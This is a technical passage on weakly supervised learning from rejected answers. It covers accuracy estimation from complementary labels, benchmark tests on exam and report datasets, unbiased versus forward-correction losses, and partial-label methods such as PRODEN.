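This equation is quadratic in A. In the example, S_o is 75, S_c is 930 and T is 95, so the solution is A = 0.779. The two methods nearly always agree this closely on large samples, as Yin and colleagues also show mathematically.

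Inverse-variance weighting and maximum likelihood differ when one of the samples looks perfect. If the system avoids every rejection, V_c is estimated as zero, so inverse-variance weighting gives the rejections all the weight and returns 100%, even if the ordinary labels show mistakes. Maximum likelihood doesn't have this flaw. A milder form of the problem affects less extreme samples. For a system that is right more than half the time, an estimate that is too high by chance also looks more precise, so it gets too much weight. Yin and colleagues point out that estimating the weight from separate data makes the combination unbiased again, though they didn't do this in their experiments.

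When each question gets one random query, the confirmed answers should get at least half the weight, even though they make up only one label in K. When the model's accuracy is low, they should get almost all of it. Most of the precision may therefore come from specialists who can confirm an answer, which weakens the case for the method as a way to use people who can only rule answers out.

### Tests on exam questions

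Yin and colleagues first tested the estimators on four sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers. They used 9,795 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and 11,751 five-option mathematics problems that they built from the MATH collection. The other questions had four options and came from MedQA, which is drawn from US medical licensing exams, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1-nano answered the mathematics problems and GPT-5-nano answered the rest. Both are small OpenAI models from 2025.

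In each of three runs, the researchers drew 300 questions with ordinary labels (120 for GPQA) and generated rejections by picking a random wrong option for each question in a further set. The table shows the average estimated accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation within a run, in percentage points, in parentheses. The "matched" column uses as many rejections as the exchange rate requires, about 3,400 for MMLU-Pro and 950 for MedQA. The last column uses inverse-variance weighting to combine the ordinary labels with K−1 times as many rejections.

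| Test | All answers | Ordinary labels | Same number of rejections | Matched rejections | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 78.3 (2.4) | 77.0 (8.0) | 75.7 (2.5) | 78.0 (1.8) |
| MedQA | 92.7 | 92.9 (1.5) | 92.7 (2.7) | 90.6 (1.7) | 91.9 (1.1) |
| GPQA | 59.5 | 64.2 (4.4) | 59.2 (9.4) | 63.7 (4.3) | 65.1 (3.3) |
| MATH | 44.2 | 47.6 (2.9) | 48.4 (7.7) | 41.1 (2.9) | 44.9 (2.4) |
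| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning | 83.9 | 84.9 (2.1) | 80.4 (5.0) | 81.4 (2.3) | 83.9 (1.6) |

The estimates from rejections alone are roughly correct, but they are noisy when the sample is small. On MMLU-Pro, estimates from 300 rejections varied by 12.5 points between runs, more than the 8.0 points the formula predicts.

The standard deviations in the matched column come from the variance formula, so their closeness to those for ordinary labels mostly confirms the arithmetic. The averages are a better test of whether the estimator is unbiased, and here the matched rejections did slightly worse than expected. Their averages differed from the full-data accuracy by 2 to 4 points in all five rows, and four of the five were too low. If the runs were independent, each difference would be about 1.6 to 2.1 standard errors. With three runs per row, and two rows that use the same mathematics problems,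 this is weak evidence of a fault, and the proof is still the main reason to trust the estimator.

Combining rejections with the ordinary labels reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates from 1.9 points to 1.4. The combined MMLU-Pro estimate used 2,700 rejections in addition to the 300 ordinary labels. On GPQA, the combined estimate was less accurate than the one from ordinary labels alone.

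### Tests on company reports and medical abstracts

Yin and colleagues used company reports and medical abstracts for tasks closer to the way experts divide up their work. The company reports come from *EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025), a collection of financial tasks based on annual reports by Japanese listed companies. One task is to identify a company's industry from its financial tables. Sugiura and colleagues merged 33 official industries into 16 and withheld the text of the reports, which often names the industry. The best language model they tested was right 41% of the time. In Yin and colleagues' version, each industry stands for one specialist analyst.

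The medical test uses the Medical Abstracts collection, which sorts summaries of research papers into five disease categories. Yin and colleagues also enlarged the set of company reports from 496 to 3,269. As before, estimated accuracy is in percent, with the within-run standard deviation in parentheses.

| Labels used | 496 company reports | 3,269 company reports | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
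| Ordinary labels only | 19.4 (7.1) | 21.7 (2.9) | 70.4 (1.0) |
| Rejections only | 10.8 (16.5) | 26.6 (5.9) | 68.8 (1.1) |
| Combined by inverse variance | 18.0 (6.5) | 22.6 (2.6) | 69.7 (0.7) |
| Combined by maximum likelihood | 17.9 (6.3) | 22.6 (2.3) | 69.7 (0.7) |

With 496 reports, the accuracy estimate from rejections alone is practically useless. It is 10.75% with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, so the system could be guessing at random (6.25%) or getting a third of the reports right. The figures are consistent with 31 ordinary labels and 465 rejections, the average split from one random query per report. About 28 of the 465 rejections led to clashes, and one more would have lowered the estimate by 3.2 points.

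Adding these 465 rejections to the 31 ordinary labels reduced the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 6.5 points. By the exchange rate, they were worth about six more labels. On the medical abstracts, with five categories and an accuracy near 70%, about five rejections were worth one label, and the gain was substantial. Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the full answer key for any of these tests, so the results show how stable the estimates are but not how accurate.

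No analysts or doctors took part in these tests, because collecting tasks beyond human ability would have cost too much. The researchers generated the rejections from known answers, which made them uniform and free of errors.

Real specialists might struggle with some of the medical abstracts. According to *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), four of the five categories are tumours, digestive diseases, nervous system diseases and cardiovascular diseases. The fifth, "general pathological conditions", includes fever, fatigue and diffuse inflammation and overlaps with the others. It is the largest category, with 4,805 of the 14,438 abstracts, but no specialty corresponds to it. A cardiologist might reasonably say "yes" to an abstract on inflammation of the heart even if its label in the answer key is "general pathological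 conditions".

### When a failure is visible

The clearest sign of trouble is an estimate below zero, which means that the system clashes with more than 1 in K−1 of the rejections. Even a system that is always wrong should not exceed that rate on average. On a four-option test with 1,000 rejections, the estimate falls below zero when there are more than 333 clashes. A system that guesses at random should produce about 250 and would almost never exceed 333 by chance. Supervisors may, for example, be rejecting correct answers, or they may tend to reject the same wrong options that the system tends to choose. The estimate cannot exceed 100%, because the number of clashes cannot be negative, so there is no equivalent warning at the top of the scale.

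With many options and few rejections, chance alone can produce a negative estimate. If the true accuracy on the 496 company reports were 20%, this would happen roughly one time in ten. It is best to report the negative number with its interval. Edwards and colleagues treat impossible estimates as evidence that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Cutting estimates off at zero, as Lee and colleagues do with their confidence intervals, removes part of that evidence. When there are only rejections, the maximum-likelihood formula returns zero whenever the simple estimate is negative, so it has the same drawback.

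Most failures of this method would still produce plausible accuracy estimates. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time on a four-option test, but supervisors prefer to reject implausible options while the system's mistakes are plausible. If its wrong answers clash with the rejections half as often as they would under uniform rejection, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Collecting more rejections would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting the error.

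Correct answers from another source can expose an error this large. With 100 such answers and 1,000 rejections, the two accuracy estimates should rarely differ by more than about ten points. The number of confirmations provides another check and requires no extra data. If each question has four options and the specialists are accurate, 1,000 random queries should produce about 250 confirmations, give or take 27, however common each answer is. A count of 200 would suggest that specialists are rejecting about a fifth of the correct answers put to them, or that some questions don't have the correct answer among their options.

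## Training on one rejection per example

Training a system is harder than measuring the accuracy of a finished one, because the learner needs a loss for every example and ordinary losses require the correct answer. The learner can either rewrite the loss so that it depends on the rejected answer but has the same expected value, or train a model to predict the rejections. Rewriting the loss gives an unbiased estimate of the risk, but with neural networks it produced less accurate classifiers than predicting the rejections in most comparisons.

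### Rewriting the loss

L_j is the loss the classifier would incur on an example if answer j were correct. The learner can calculate all K losses from the classifier's output, but which one applies is unknown. If answer j is correct with probability p_j, the expected loss on the example is the sum of p_j × L_j over all j.

The probability r_k that the supervisor rejects answer k is a linear function of these probabilities, because r_k is the sum of T_jk × p_j. If T is invertible, the learner can express the p_j in terms of the r_k and substitute them into the expected loss. The result is

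sum of p_j × L_j over all j = sum of r_k × M_k over all k

where M_k, the rewritten loss for a rejection of answer k, is the sum of (T⁻¹)_kj × L_j over all j. The right-hand side is an average over rejections, so the learner can estimate it by calculating M_k for the rejected answer of each example and averaging the results.

Under the uniform assumption, the inverse of T has −(K−2) on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. The rewritten loss is then

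M_k = −(K−1) × L_k + (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_K)

To check this formula directly, suppose answer j is correct and the supervisor rejects each of the K−1 wrong answers equally often. The average of (K−1) × L_k over the wrong answers is the sum of their losses. Subtracting it from the sum of all K losses leaves L_j, the ordinary loss. With the zero-one loss, the formula gives the accuracy estimate from the previous section.

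### From a few losses to any loss

Ishida and colleagues published a more restricted version in 2017. Their estimator averaged a loss on the rejected answer, multiplied the average by K−1 and added a constant. This works only if the losses for the K possible rejections add up to the same number whatever the classifier outputs. The loss for rejecting an answer and the ordinary loss for that answer must also add up to a constant.

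To meet these conditions, they built their losses from a two-class loss ℓ(z) with ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = 1, such as the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z). The two-class loss can compare each class with the rest, or compare classes in pairs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, doesn't meet the conditions. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so it can grow without limit and the K losses cannot have a constant sum.

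The method was also much less accurate with more classes. Ishida and colleagues trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits with 500 images per digit, a quarter of which they held out for tuning. Accuracy was about 95% with three digits and 56 to 59% with all ten.

In 2018 Ishida and colleagues removed the restriction by keeping the sum of the K losses in the formula and calculating it for each example. The sum requires no label, so the estimator works with any loss and any model. This allowed training on rejections with cross-entropy and other losses that have no upper limit, but the formula multiplies these losses by a negative number.

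### A worked example

Suppose there are four answers, answer 1 is correct, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. Their cross-entropy losses are 0.511, 1.609, 1.897 and 2.996, which add up to 7.013. An ordinary label would give a loss of 0.511. The table shows what the learner calculates from a rejection.

| Rejected answer | Sum of the four losses | Three times the rejected answer's loss | Rewritten loss |
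|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.013 | 4.828 | 2.185 |
| 3 | 7.013 | 5.691 | 1.322 |
| 4 | 7.013 | 8.987 | −1.974 |

The mean of the three rewritten losses is 0.511, as it should be in theory. Their order also makes sense, because the loss is highest when the supervisor rejects the wrong answer to which the model gave the highest probability. But none of the three is close to 0.511, and one is negative, although cross-entropy never is.

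When the supervisor has rejected answer 4, the rewritten loss is L_1 + L_2 + L_3 − 2L_4, which the model can reduce by making answer 4 less likely. If the probability of answer 4 falls from 0.05 to 0.0001 and answer 1 gains the difference, the rewritten loss falls from −1.974 to −14.5, while the ordinary loss falls only from 0.511 to 0.431. As the probability of answer 4 approaches zero, the rewritten loss goes to minus infinity.

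With one rejection per example, no other losses rise to offset the fall. If the training data also contained rejections of answers 2 and 3 for this example, the losses for those rejections would rise to 8.3 and 7.5, and the mean would again equal the ordinary loss.

A flexible network can memorise which answer the supervisor rejected for each training example, and so reach an arbitrarily low training loss without learning which answers are right. A simple model is less able to do this, because it has to treat similar examples alike and similar examples have different rejected answers.

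### Negative risk during training

Ishida and colleagues saw this happen in 2018 when they trained two models on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The linear model's average training loss fell below zero after about 100 of 300 passes through the data. Its test accuracy peaked at about the same time, then gradually declined. The other model, a small neural network, reached negative training loss much sooner, and its accuracy dropped sharply.

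The 2017 losses have a milder form of the same problem. They are bounded, so the estimated risk cannot go to minus infinity, but it can still fall well below zero. For the version that compares each class with the rest, the lower limit is −(K−2) with K classes, or −8 with ten.

Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, tested whether the fault lies in the formula or in having only one rejection per example. They trained the same networks in three ways:

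- with ordinary labels
- with one random rejection per example, which stayed fixed throughout training
- with a new random rejection for each example on every pass.

When each example kept the same rejection throughout training, the average training loss became strongly negative, especially for the more flexible networks. When a new rejection was drawn on each pass, the loss fluctuated but did not stay negative. The formula was the same in both cases, so the cause is the single fixed rejection. Drawing new correct rejections requires knowing the right answer, so resampling is not a practical remedy. Over 300 passes through ten-class data, each wrong answer for an example is drawn about 33 times, which in effect gives the network ordinary labels.

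### Unbiased gradients that point the wrong way

A network learns by repeatedly using the gradient of the loss to adjust its parameters so that the loss falls. Chou and colleagues prove that an unbiased loss also has an unbiased gradient, one whose average over all possible rejections equals the gradient from the ordinary label. The gradient from any one rejection can still be very different.

The four-answer example shows how large the difference is. A network usually produces a score for each answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The table shows how a small training step would change each score, in arbitrary units.

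| Label | Answer 1 (correct) | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Rejection of answer 2 | +0.40 | −2.20 | +0.85 | +0.95 |
| Rejection of answer 3 | +0.40 | +0.80 | −2.15 | +0.95 |
| Rejection of answer 4 | +0.40 | +0.80 | +0.85 | −2.05 |

Each rejection raises the correct answer's score by the right amount, but it lowers the rejected answer's score far too much and raises the other wrong answers' scores by more than the correct one's. When the supervisor rejects answer 4, the combined change in scores is almost at right angles to the change from the ordinary label.

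For cross-entropy with K possible answers, the squared distance between the score gradient from a rejection and the score gradient from the correct label is (K−1)(K−2). That is 6 for four answers, 72 for ten and 9,702 for 100. The distance doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so the noise in the score gradients doesn't shrink as the model improves.

Averaging over many examples reduces this noise if the network treats those examples alike. A flexible network can instead fit each example's rejection separately, and then the errors don't cancel.

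### Correcting the negative terms

Ishida and colleagues proposed two corrections along with their 2018 estimator. Both split the estimated risk into K parts, one for each answer that might be correct. The non-negative correction works as follows:

1. For each answer k, average the loss L_k over all the examples, as if k were correct for every one of them.
2. Estimate how much of this average comes from examples where k is wrong. Under the uniform assumption, the supervisor rejects k for one in K−1 of them, so the learner adds up L_k over the examples with that rejection, divides by the total number of examples and multiplies by K−1.
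3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The difference estimates the part of the risk that comes from examples where k is correct.
4. If the difference is negative, replace it with zero, because the true value cannot be negative. Then add up the K parts.

In practice the learner does this for one small batch of examples at a time. Setting a part to zero also makes its gradient zero, so the batch no longer pushes that part lower. This stops the overfitting on that batch from getting worse but doesn't reverse it.

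Gradient ascent tries to reverse it. If every part is above a chosen threshold, which was zero in the experiments, the learner takes a normal training step. Otherwise, it takes a step in the opposite direction using only the parts below the threshold, which raises them. The learner can make these reverse steps smaller than normal ones.

Both corrected objectives are biased estimates of the risk and still start from the rewritten loss, which puts a large multiplier on the rejected answer.

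### Surrogate complementary losses

The earlier method first replaced the zero-one loss with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, then rewrote the smooth loss for rejections. Chou and colleagues reversed this order by rewriting the zero-one loss first. This gives the relation behind the accuracy estimate, that the error rate is K−1 times the clash rate. The learner therefore needs only a smooth loss that increases with the probability of the rejected answer, which they call a surrogate complementary loss.

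One of them is the negative learning loss, which Kim and colleagues had introduced in 2019 for training on noisy labels:

loss = −log(1 − probability of the rejected answer)

In the four-answer example, the loss is 0.223, 0.163 or 0.051 when the supervisor rejects answer 2, 3 or 4. It is never negative, and reducing the probability of answer 4 from 0.05 to zero lowers it by only 0.051. A network can still memorise the rejections, but making an already unlikely answer less likely reduces the loss only slightly. Chou and colleagues also tested an exponential loss, which is e raised to the probability of the rejected answer.

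The changes to the scores are also much smaller. Rejecting answer 4 changes the four scores by +0.03, +0.01, +0.01 and −0.05. Averaged over the three possible rejections, the changes are +0.10, −0.05, −0.03 and −0.01. These averages are about a quarter the size of the changes from the correct label, in almost the same direction. The loss is biased, but in this example the bias mostly makes the steps smaller, which a higher learning rate can offset.

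Chou and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, a deep network for images. To compare the gradients fairly, they updated the network using ordinary labels and computed the other losses' gradients without applying them. The mean squared error of the gradient was 0.050 for the unbiased estimator, almost all from variance, and 0.0002 for negative learning, almost all from bias. The reported variance of the unbiased estimator, 0.101, is larger than its total error, which should be impossible, but this twofold discrepancy matters little when the errors differ by a factor of 250.

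However, a smaller gradient error doesn't always produce a more accurate classifier. Gradient ascent had by far the largest error in this test, at 31, yet it trained more accurate classifiers than the unbiased estimator or the non-negative correction. Since it sometimes steps in the opposite direction by design, closeness to the ordinary gradient may be the wrong way to judge it.

### Forward correction

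Yu and colleagues had already found a way to avoid inverting T. Their method, forward correction, trains the network to predict which answer the supervisor will reject:

1. The network produces a probability for each answer.
2. A fixed final layer multiplies these probabilities by T to give a predicted probability for each rejection.
3. The loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual rejection.
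4. After training, the user removes the final layer and chooses the answer with the highest probability.

Forward correction comes from research on noisy labels, where the counterpart of the unbiased estimator is called backward correction because it inverts the matrix. Chou and colleagues note that forward correction also performed better than backward correction there. Forward correction's training loss doesn't estimate the ordinary risk, but with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, the classifier that minimises this loss also minimises the ordinary risk.

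Under the uniform assumption, the predicted probability of rejecting answer k is (1 − p_k)/(K − 1). The forward-correction loss is therefore −log(1 − p_k) + log(K − 1), which is the negative learning loss plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the two methods should train identical classifiers, all else being equal. If a published comparison under this assumption reports a gap between them, the gap should come from something other than the loss.

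The table shows test accuracy from Chou and colleagues' main experiment, in which each example had one rejection, drawn uniformly at random and then kept fixed. All the collections have ten classes. Kuzushiji-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and ResNet is another deep network for images.

| Data and model | Unbiased estimator | Non-negative correction | Gradient ascent | Forward correction | Negative learning | Exponential loss |
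|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear model | 85.0% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, small network | 80.1% | 86.7% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 94.7% | 92.5% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST, small network | 54.3% | 56.8% | 65.7% | 64.5% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.9% | 30.8% | 37.4% | 50.6% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 29.1% | 33.8% | 41.1% | 54.6% | 53.9% | 54.4% |

With ResNet, the unbiased estimator did little better than guessing, while the three surrogate losses reached 47 to 51% accuracy. The corrections helped the flexible networks but slightly harmed the linear model, which was less able to overfit.

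The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Forward correction and negative learning have the same gradient, so the 12-point difference in their accuracies on Kuzushiji-MNIST with the small network must come from tuning, implementation or chance. The results therefore don't show which surrogate loss is best, but the gap between the surrogates and the unbiased estimator on CIFAR-10 is too large to dismiss this way.

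The ranking of forward correction and gradient ascent also varied between research groups. In Ishida and colleagues' tests with DenseNet on CIFAR-10, gradient ascent reached 36.8% and forward correction 30.8%, but Chou and colleagues found forward correction more than 13 points ahead. The two teams used different optimisers and settings.

### Predicting rejections with any model

Lin and Lin went further in *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates* by separating predicting rejections from choosing an answer. The learner first trains any model that can estimate the probability of each rejection. It then compares the estimates with every row of T and chooses the answer whose row is closest by the sum of absolute differences.

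Suppose the model predicts rejection probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 for the four medical answers. Under the uniform assumption, the heart disease row is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, which is a distance of 0.2 from the prediction. The cancer row is 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3, which is 0.6 away, and so are the other two rows. The learner chooses heart disease because its row is closest. If every example has one definite answer, sufficiently accurate estimates of the rejection probabilities guarantee an accurate classifier.

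This method works even when T has no inverse, provided its rows differ. It also works without a neural network. A nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar training examples, beat all the neural networks that Lin and Lin tested on Kuzushiji-MNIST, though those networks had only one hidden layer.

Lin and Lin also show that forward correction and negative learning are special cases of their framework. With uniform rejections on MNIST, the two reached 94.4% and 94.3%, which supports the view that they are equivalent in that setting. In a strongly biased setting, three of the wrong answers for each correct answer together received 75% of the rejections, another three 24%, and the last three 1%. Forward correction with the true T still reached 95.3%, but negative learning fell to 27.5% and gradient ascent to 33.8%, because both treated the rejections as uniform.

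In *Discriminative Complementary-Label Learning with Weighted Loss*, Gao and Zhang (2021) tried to predict rejections without T. They subtract each answer's probability from 1 and apply softmax to the results, so less likely answers get a higher predicted chance of rejection. They then give more weight to answers that already have a low probability, which widens the gap between those answers and the probable one.

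Gao and Zhang wanted to avoid assumptions about how supervisors choose what to reject, but their formula contains one. Even if a model is certain of the right answer among four, the formula gives an 11% chance that the supervisor will reject that answer. With uniform rejections, the weighted method reached 83.4% accuracy on clothing images with a small network, compared with 82.3% for forward correction. It trailed gradient ascent on Kuzushiji-MNIST, 67.0% to 69.6%. In Lin and Lin's test with strong bias, the method fell to 26.7% on MNIST, so it did not remove the need for T.

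### What the work of 2025 and 2026 adds

The largest recent gains have come from changing the data instead of the loss. *Intra-Cluster Mixup* (Mai and Lin, 2025) lets similar images share their rejections by adapting Mixup, a standard technique that blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions. If one image is labelled "not a ship" and the other "not a frog", the blended image counts partly against each class.

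Ordinary Mixup can create false labels when training on rejections. If one image shows a frog and the other is labeled "not a frog", that label is false for part of the blend. On CIFAR-10, such errors affected 15.8% of the blended examples. Removing these errors with the help of the correct labels raised accuracy by 7 points, and blending only images of the same class added another 11.

Since the correct labels are normally unknown, Mai and Lin form clusters much as BICL does and blend only images from the same cluster. On MNIST, this reduced the share of false rejections from 16.2% to 0.95%. The table shows the effect on accuracy for two losses. The rejections were simulated except in the last row, where people supplied them.

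| Data | Negative learning | With clustered blending | Forward correction | With clustered blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-20 | 24.1% | 39.2% | 23.2% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, human rejections | 37.6% | 56.6% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

The method addresses the cause that Chou and colleagues identified, since each image now benefits from its neighbours' different rejections. The gain was at least about 14 points in every row. But much of the extra information comes from the clusters, so the method depends on similar images having the same answer. Mai and Lin did not test it on CIFAR-100, because existing methods fail there with uniform rejections.

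BICL, which Mai and colleagues used to make CIFAR-100 feasible, also depends on a suitable loss. It reached 46.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with forward correction. With the unbiased estimator, it reached 9.6% using the non-negative correction and 1.1%, no better than guessing, using gradient ascent. Even on CIFAR-10, the two corrected estimators reached only 43% and 46%, little more than half the accuracy of forward correction.

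The unbiased estimators still failed when given better rejections. Mai and colleagues attribute these failures to the estimators' reliance on uniform rejections. Inverting T may also have contributed, because the researchers estimated T from a few correct labels and inversion can magnify small errors. Forward correction uses the same estimate without inverting it.

Newer risk estimators include one by Zhang and colleagues (2025), which replaces the corrections with absolute differences from known targets. If four diseases are equally common and rejections are uniform, a third of the patients labelled "not cancer" have heart disease. For a suitable bounded loss, that fraction determines the average loss a perfect classifier would have on this group if "heart disease" were treated as the answer for everyone in it. Training minimises the absolute difference between the model's actual average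 loss and this target, so the objective cannot become negative.

On MNIST the new objective reached 92.3%, while two existing losses for rejections each reached 93.4%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective has no significant overall advantage for this kind of data. It may still be useful as a single method for several kinds of weak supervision, which was their main aim.

Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an unbiased estimator that doesn't need the uniform assumption. It borrows an assumption from learning with positive and unlabelled examples, that the chance of receiving a label doesn't depend on the features of the examples eligible for it. This estimator also overfits, so relaxing the uniform assumption evidently doesn't remove the instability, and they add another risk correction to deal with the overfitting.

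Forward correction is therefore the sensible default for training a neural network on one rejection per example. Negative learning is equivalent to it when the rejections are uniform. If similar examples cluster well, sharing rejections between them is likely to help more than searching for another loss.

### Why the estimator can still measure accuracy

An unbiased estimator is reliable for evaluation because the model is fixed before anyone looks at the test rejections. The model's errors therefore do not depend on which answers the supervisor happened to reject, and overestimates and underestimates cancel as the number of rejections grows. During training, the optimiser searches for the parameters with the lowest estimated risk on one fixed set of rejections. This search favours parameters whose risk is underestimated, so the lowest estimate is biased downward even if the estimate for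 each candidate is unbiased.

The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates and the noise in each estimate. Suppose a thousand models each have 30% accuracy on a ten-class task, and 5,000 uniform rejections give each estimate a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the model with the highest estimate would appear about 11 points more accurate than it is. A neural network's parameters allow far more than a thousand candidates.

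With the zero-one loss, the rewritten loss is K−1 when the model chooses the rejected answer and 0 otherwise. With cross-entropy, the rewritten loss has no upper or lower bound, so a few extremely confident predictions can dominate the average.

Ishida and colleagues also tested the unbiased estimator as a way to choose between models trained with two other methods, using four datasets. Compared with selection by each method's own loss, accuracy rose in four of the eight cases, stayed the same in one and fell in three. The largest change was a fall from 33.4% to 25.9% on CIFAR-10. They conclude that results were similar or better in most cases, but these results only weakly support using the estimator to select models. Each selection involved 1,500 candidates (six learning rates and 250 passes through the data), enough for chance to affect the outcome.

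The estimator seems safer when it is used to choose among few candidates. Lin and Lin used its zero-one version to choose among five learning rates for forward correction, which reached 94.4% on MNIST. A nearly identical method reached the same accuracy when they chose the learning rate by how well the model predicted held-out rejections. This second criterion works without inverting T, though it doesn't estimate accuracy.

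The same risk applies to the automated search that Yin and colleagues guide with rejections. The winner's score tends to be too high even if every rejection is correct. Measuring the winner's true accuracy requires rejections that were not used in the search.

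## Training when several answers remain possible

Suppose a patient has heart disease, cancer, a neurological disease, an infection or an autoimmune disease. A cardiologist, an oncologist and a neurologist see the patient, and each rules out the disease in their own field. This leaves a candidate set of two, infection and autoimmune disease. If all five diseases were equally likely beforehand, the specialists have supplied 1.32 of the 2.32 bits needed for a diagnosis. The remaining bit has to come from patients with similar records, including some whose candidate sets contain only one of these two diseases.

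### Splitting the set or keeping it whole

The quickest way to use three rejections is to copy the example three times, attach one rejection to each copy and train as before. Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2020) object in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* that this dilutes the information, because each copy leaves four candidate answers when the three rejections together leave only two.

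They therefore extended the unbiased risk estimator to whole sets. If the supervisor has rejected s answers, the rewritten loss is

sum of the candidates' losses − ((K−1−s)/s) × sum of the rejected answers' losses

The formula assumes that every set of s wrong answers is equally likely to be ruled out. The remaining candidates are then the right answer and K−1−s wrong answers chosen at random. The rejected answers are also a random sample of the wrong ones, so their average loss matches that of the wrong candidates on average. Subtracting K−1−s times this average from the candidates' total loss therefore leaves, on average, the loss on the right answer.

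With five options, the multiplier on the rejected answers' losses is 3 after one rejection, 1/3 after three and 0 after four, at which point the formula becomes the ordinary loss. More rejections therefore make the estimate more stable, but with cross-entropy it still has no lower limit until only one candidate remains, so Feng and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the estimated risk.

Averaging the single-rejection loss over the three copies gives the sum of all five losses minus four times the average loss on the rejected answers, which equals the loss for the whole set. This holds for any K and s, so splitting the set can lose information only with other kinds of loss.

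### Averaging or identifying

The averaging strategy treats all candidates alike. If S is the candidate set and |S| is its size, then

loss = (1/|S|) × sum of L_j over the candidates j in S

*Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (Cabannes, Rudi and Bach, 2020) points out that giving every label in the set equal weight is, on average, the same as training on one label drawn at random from the set. This can work if the correct label is still drawn most often. For example, if every infection patient's set contains infection and one random wrong disease, infection is drawn half the time and each of the other four diseases an eighth of the time.

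The identification strategy is to work out during training which candidate is right. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, prefer it to averaging over the candidates, because several wrong candidates can outweigh the right one in an average. Their starting point is to count only the smallest loss in the set, which treats the model's best guess as correct. But the model's early guesses are poor, and if it starts with a wrong candidate, training will keep reinforcing it.

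### Progressive identification

PRODEN, the algorithm that Lv and colleagues propose, shifts the weight between candidates gradually:

1. All candidates for an example start with equal weights that add up to 1. Rejected answers get zero.
2. The model takes a training step on the weighted sum of the candidates' losses.
3. Each candidate's new weight is the model's probability for it, divided by the model's total probability for all the candidates.
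4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for every batch of examples, so the weights and the model change together.

Suppose the patient with two candidates has an infection. Two rounds might go as follows, with made-up model probabilities:

| Stage | Model: infection | Model: autoimmune | Model: other three | Weight: infection | Weight: autoimmune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After round 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
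| After round 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Suppose the first round had instead left the model at 0.30 for infection and 0.45 for autoimmune disease, giving weights of 0.40 and 0.60. With cross-entropy, a training step raises each candidate's score in proportion to its weight minus its probability, which is 0.10 for infection and 0.15 for autoimmune disease. Both gain at the expense of the rejected diseases, but autoimmune disease, the wrong answer, gains more. Its weight therefore grows in the next round, and nothing in this patient's candidate set can reverse the mistake.

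Training on other patients can reverse this. If similar patients' sets nearly always include infection but only sometimes include autoimmune disease, training on those patients raises the model's probability of infection for this patient too. PRODEN relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn common patterns before they memorise individual examples.

The timing of the updates affects accuracy. One of Lv and colleagues' tests used newsgroup posts in 20 topics. Each wrong topic stayed in the set with probability 0.7, which left about 14 candidates per post. A linear model trained with PRODEN reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 52.4% when the candidate weights changed only once every 100 passes through the data. With neural networks, PRODEN also beat a version that never updated the candidate weights and one that moved all the weight at once to the candidate currently rated most likely.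 *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (2025) has since adapted PRODEN to uncertain diagnoses from recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

### Random candidate sets

*Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) derives almost the same algorithm by rewriting the risk. It assumes that the candidate set is never the full set of K answers and that every other set containing the right answer is equally likely. There are 2^(K−1) − 1 such sets, or 15 when K = 5. Su and colleagues' questions about random groups would produce such data if every group were equally likely to be drawn and the questioner kept only the groups that got a "yes".

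Write P_S for the total probability of the candidates, which is the sum of p_j over the answers in S. The ordinary risk is then

R(f) = ½ × E[sum of (p_j/P_S) × L_j over all K answers]

A method with such a formula is risk-consistent. The formula requires the true probabilities, which are unknown, so the learner uses the model's own probabilities instead and sets those of the rejected answers to zero. The result is half of PRODEN's weighted loss, so the same classifier minimizes both.

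The paper's other method extends forward correction from predicting a single rejection to predicting the whole candidate set. Like forward correction, it is only classifier-consistent: given enough data it finds the best classifier, but without estimating the ordinary risk. With P_S now calculated from the model's probabilities, the loss is

loss = −log(P_S) + log(2^(K−1) − 1)

If the supervisor has rejected only answer k, P_S is 1 − p_k and the loss equals the negative-learning loss plus a constant. A full transition matrix would need a column for every possible candidate set, about 10³⁰ columns when K is 100, but the formula uses only the candidates' probabilities.

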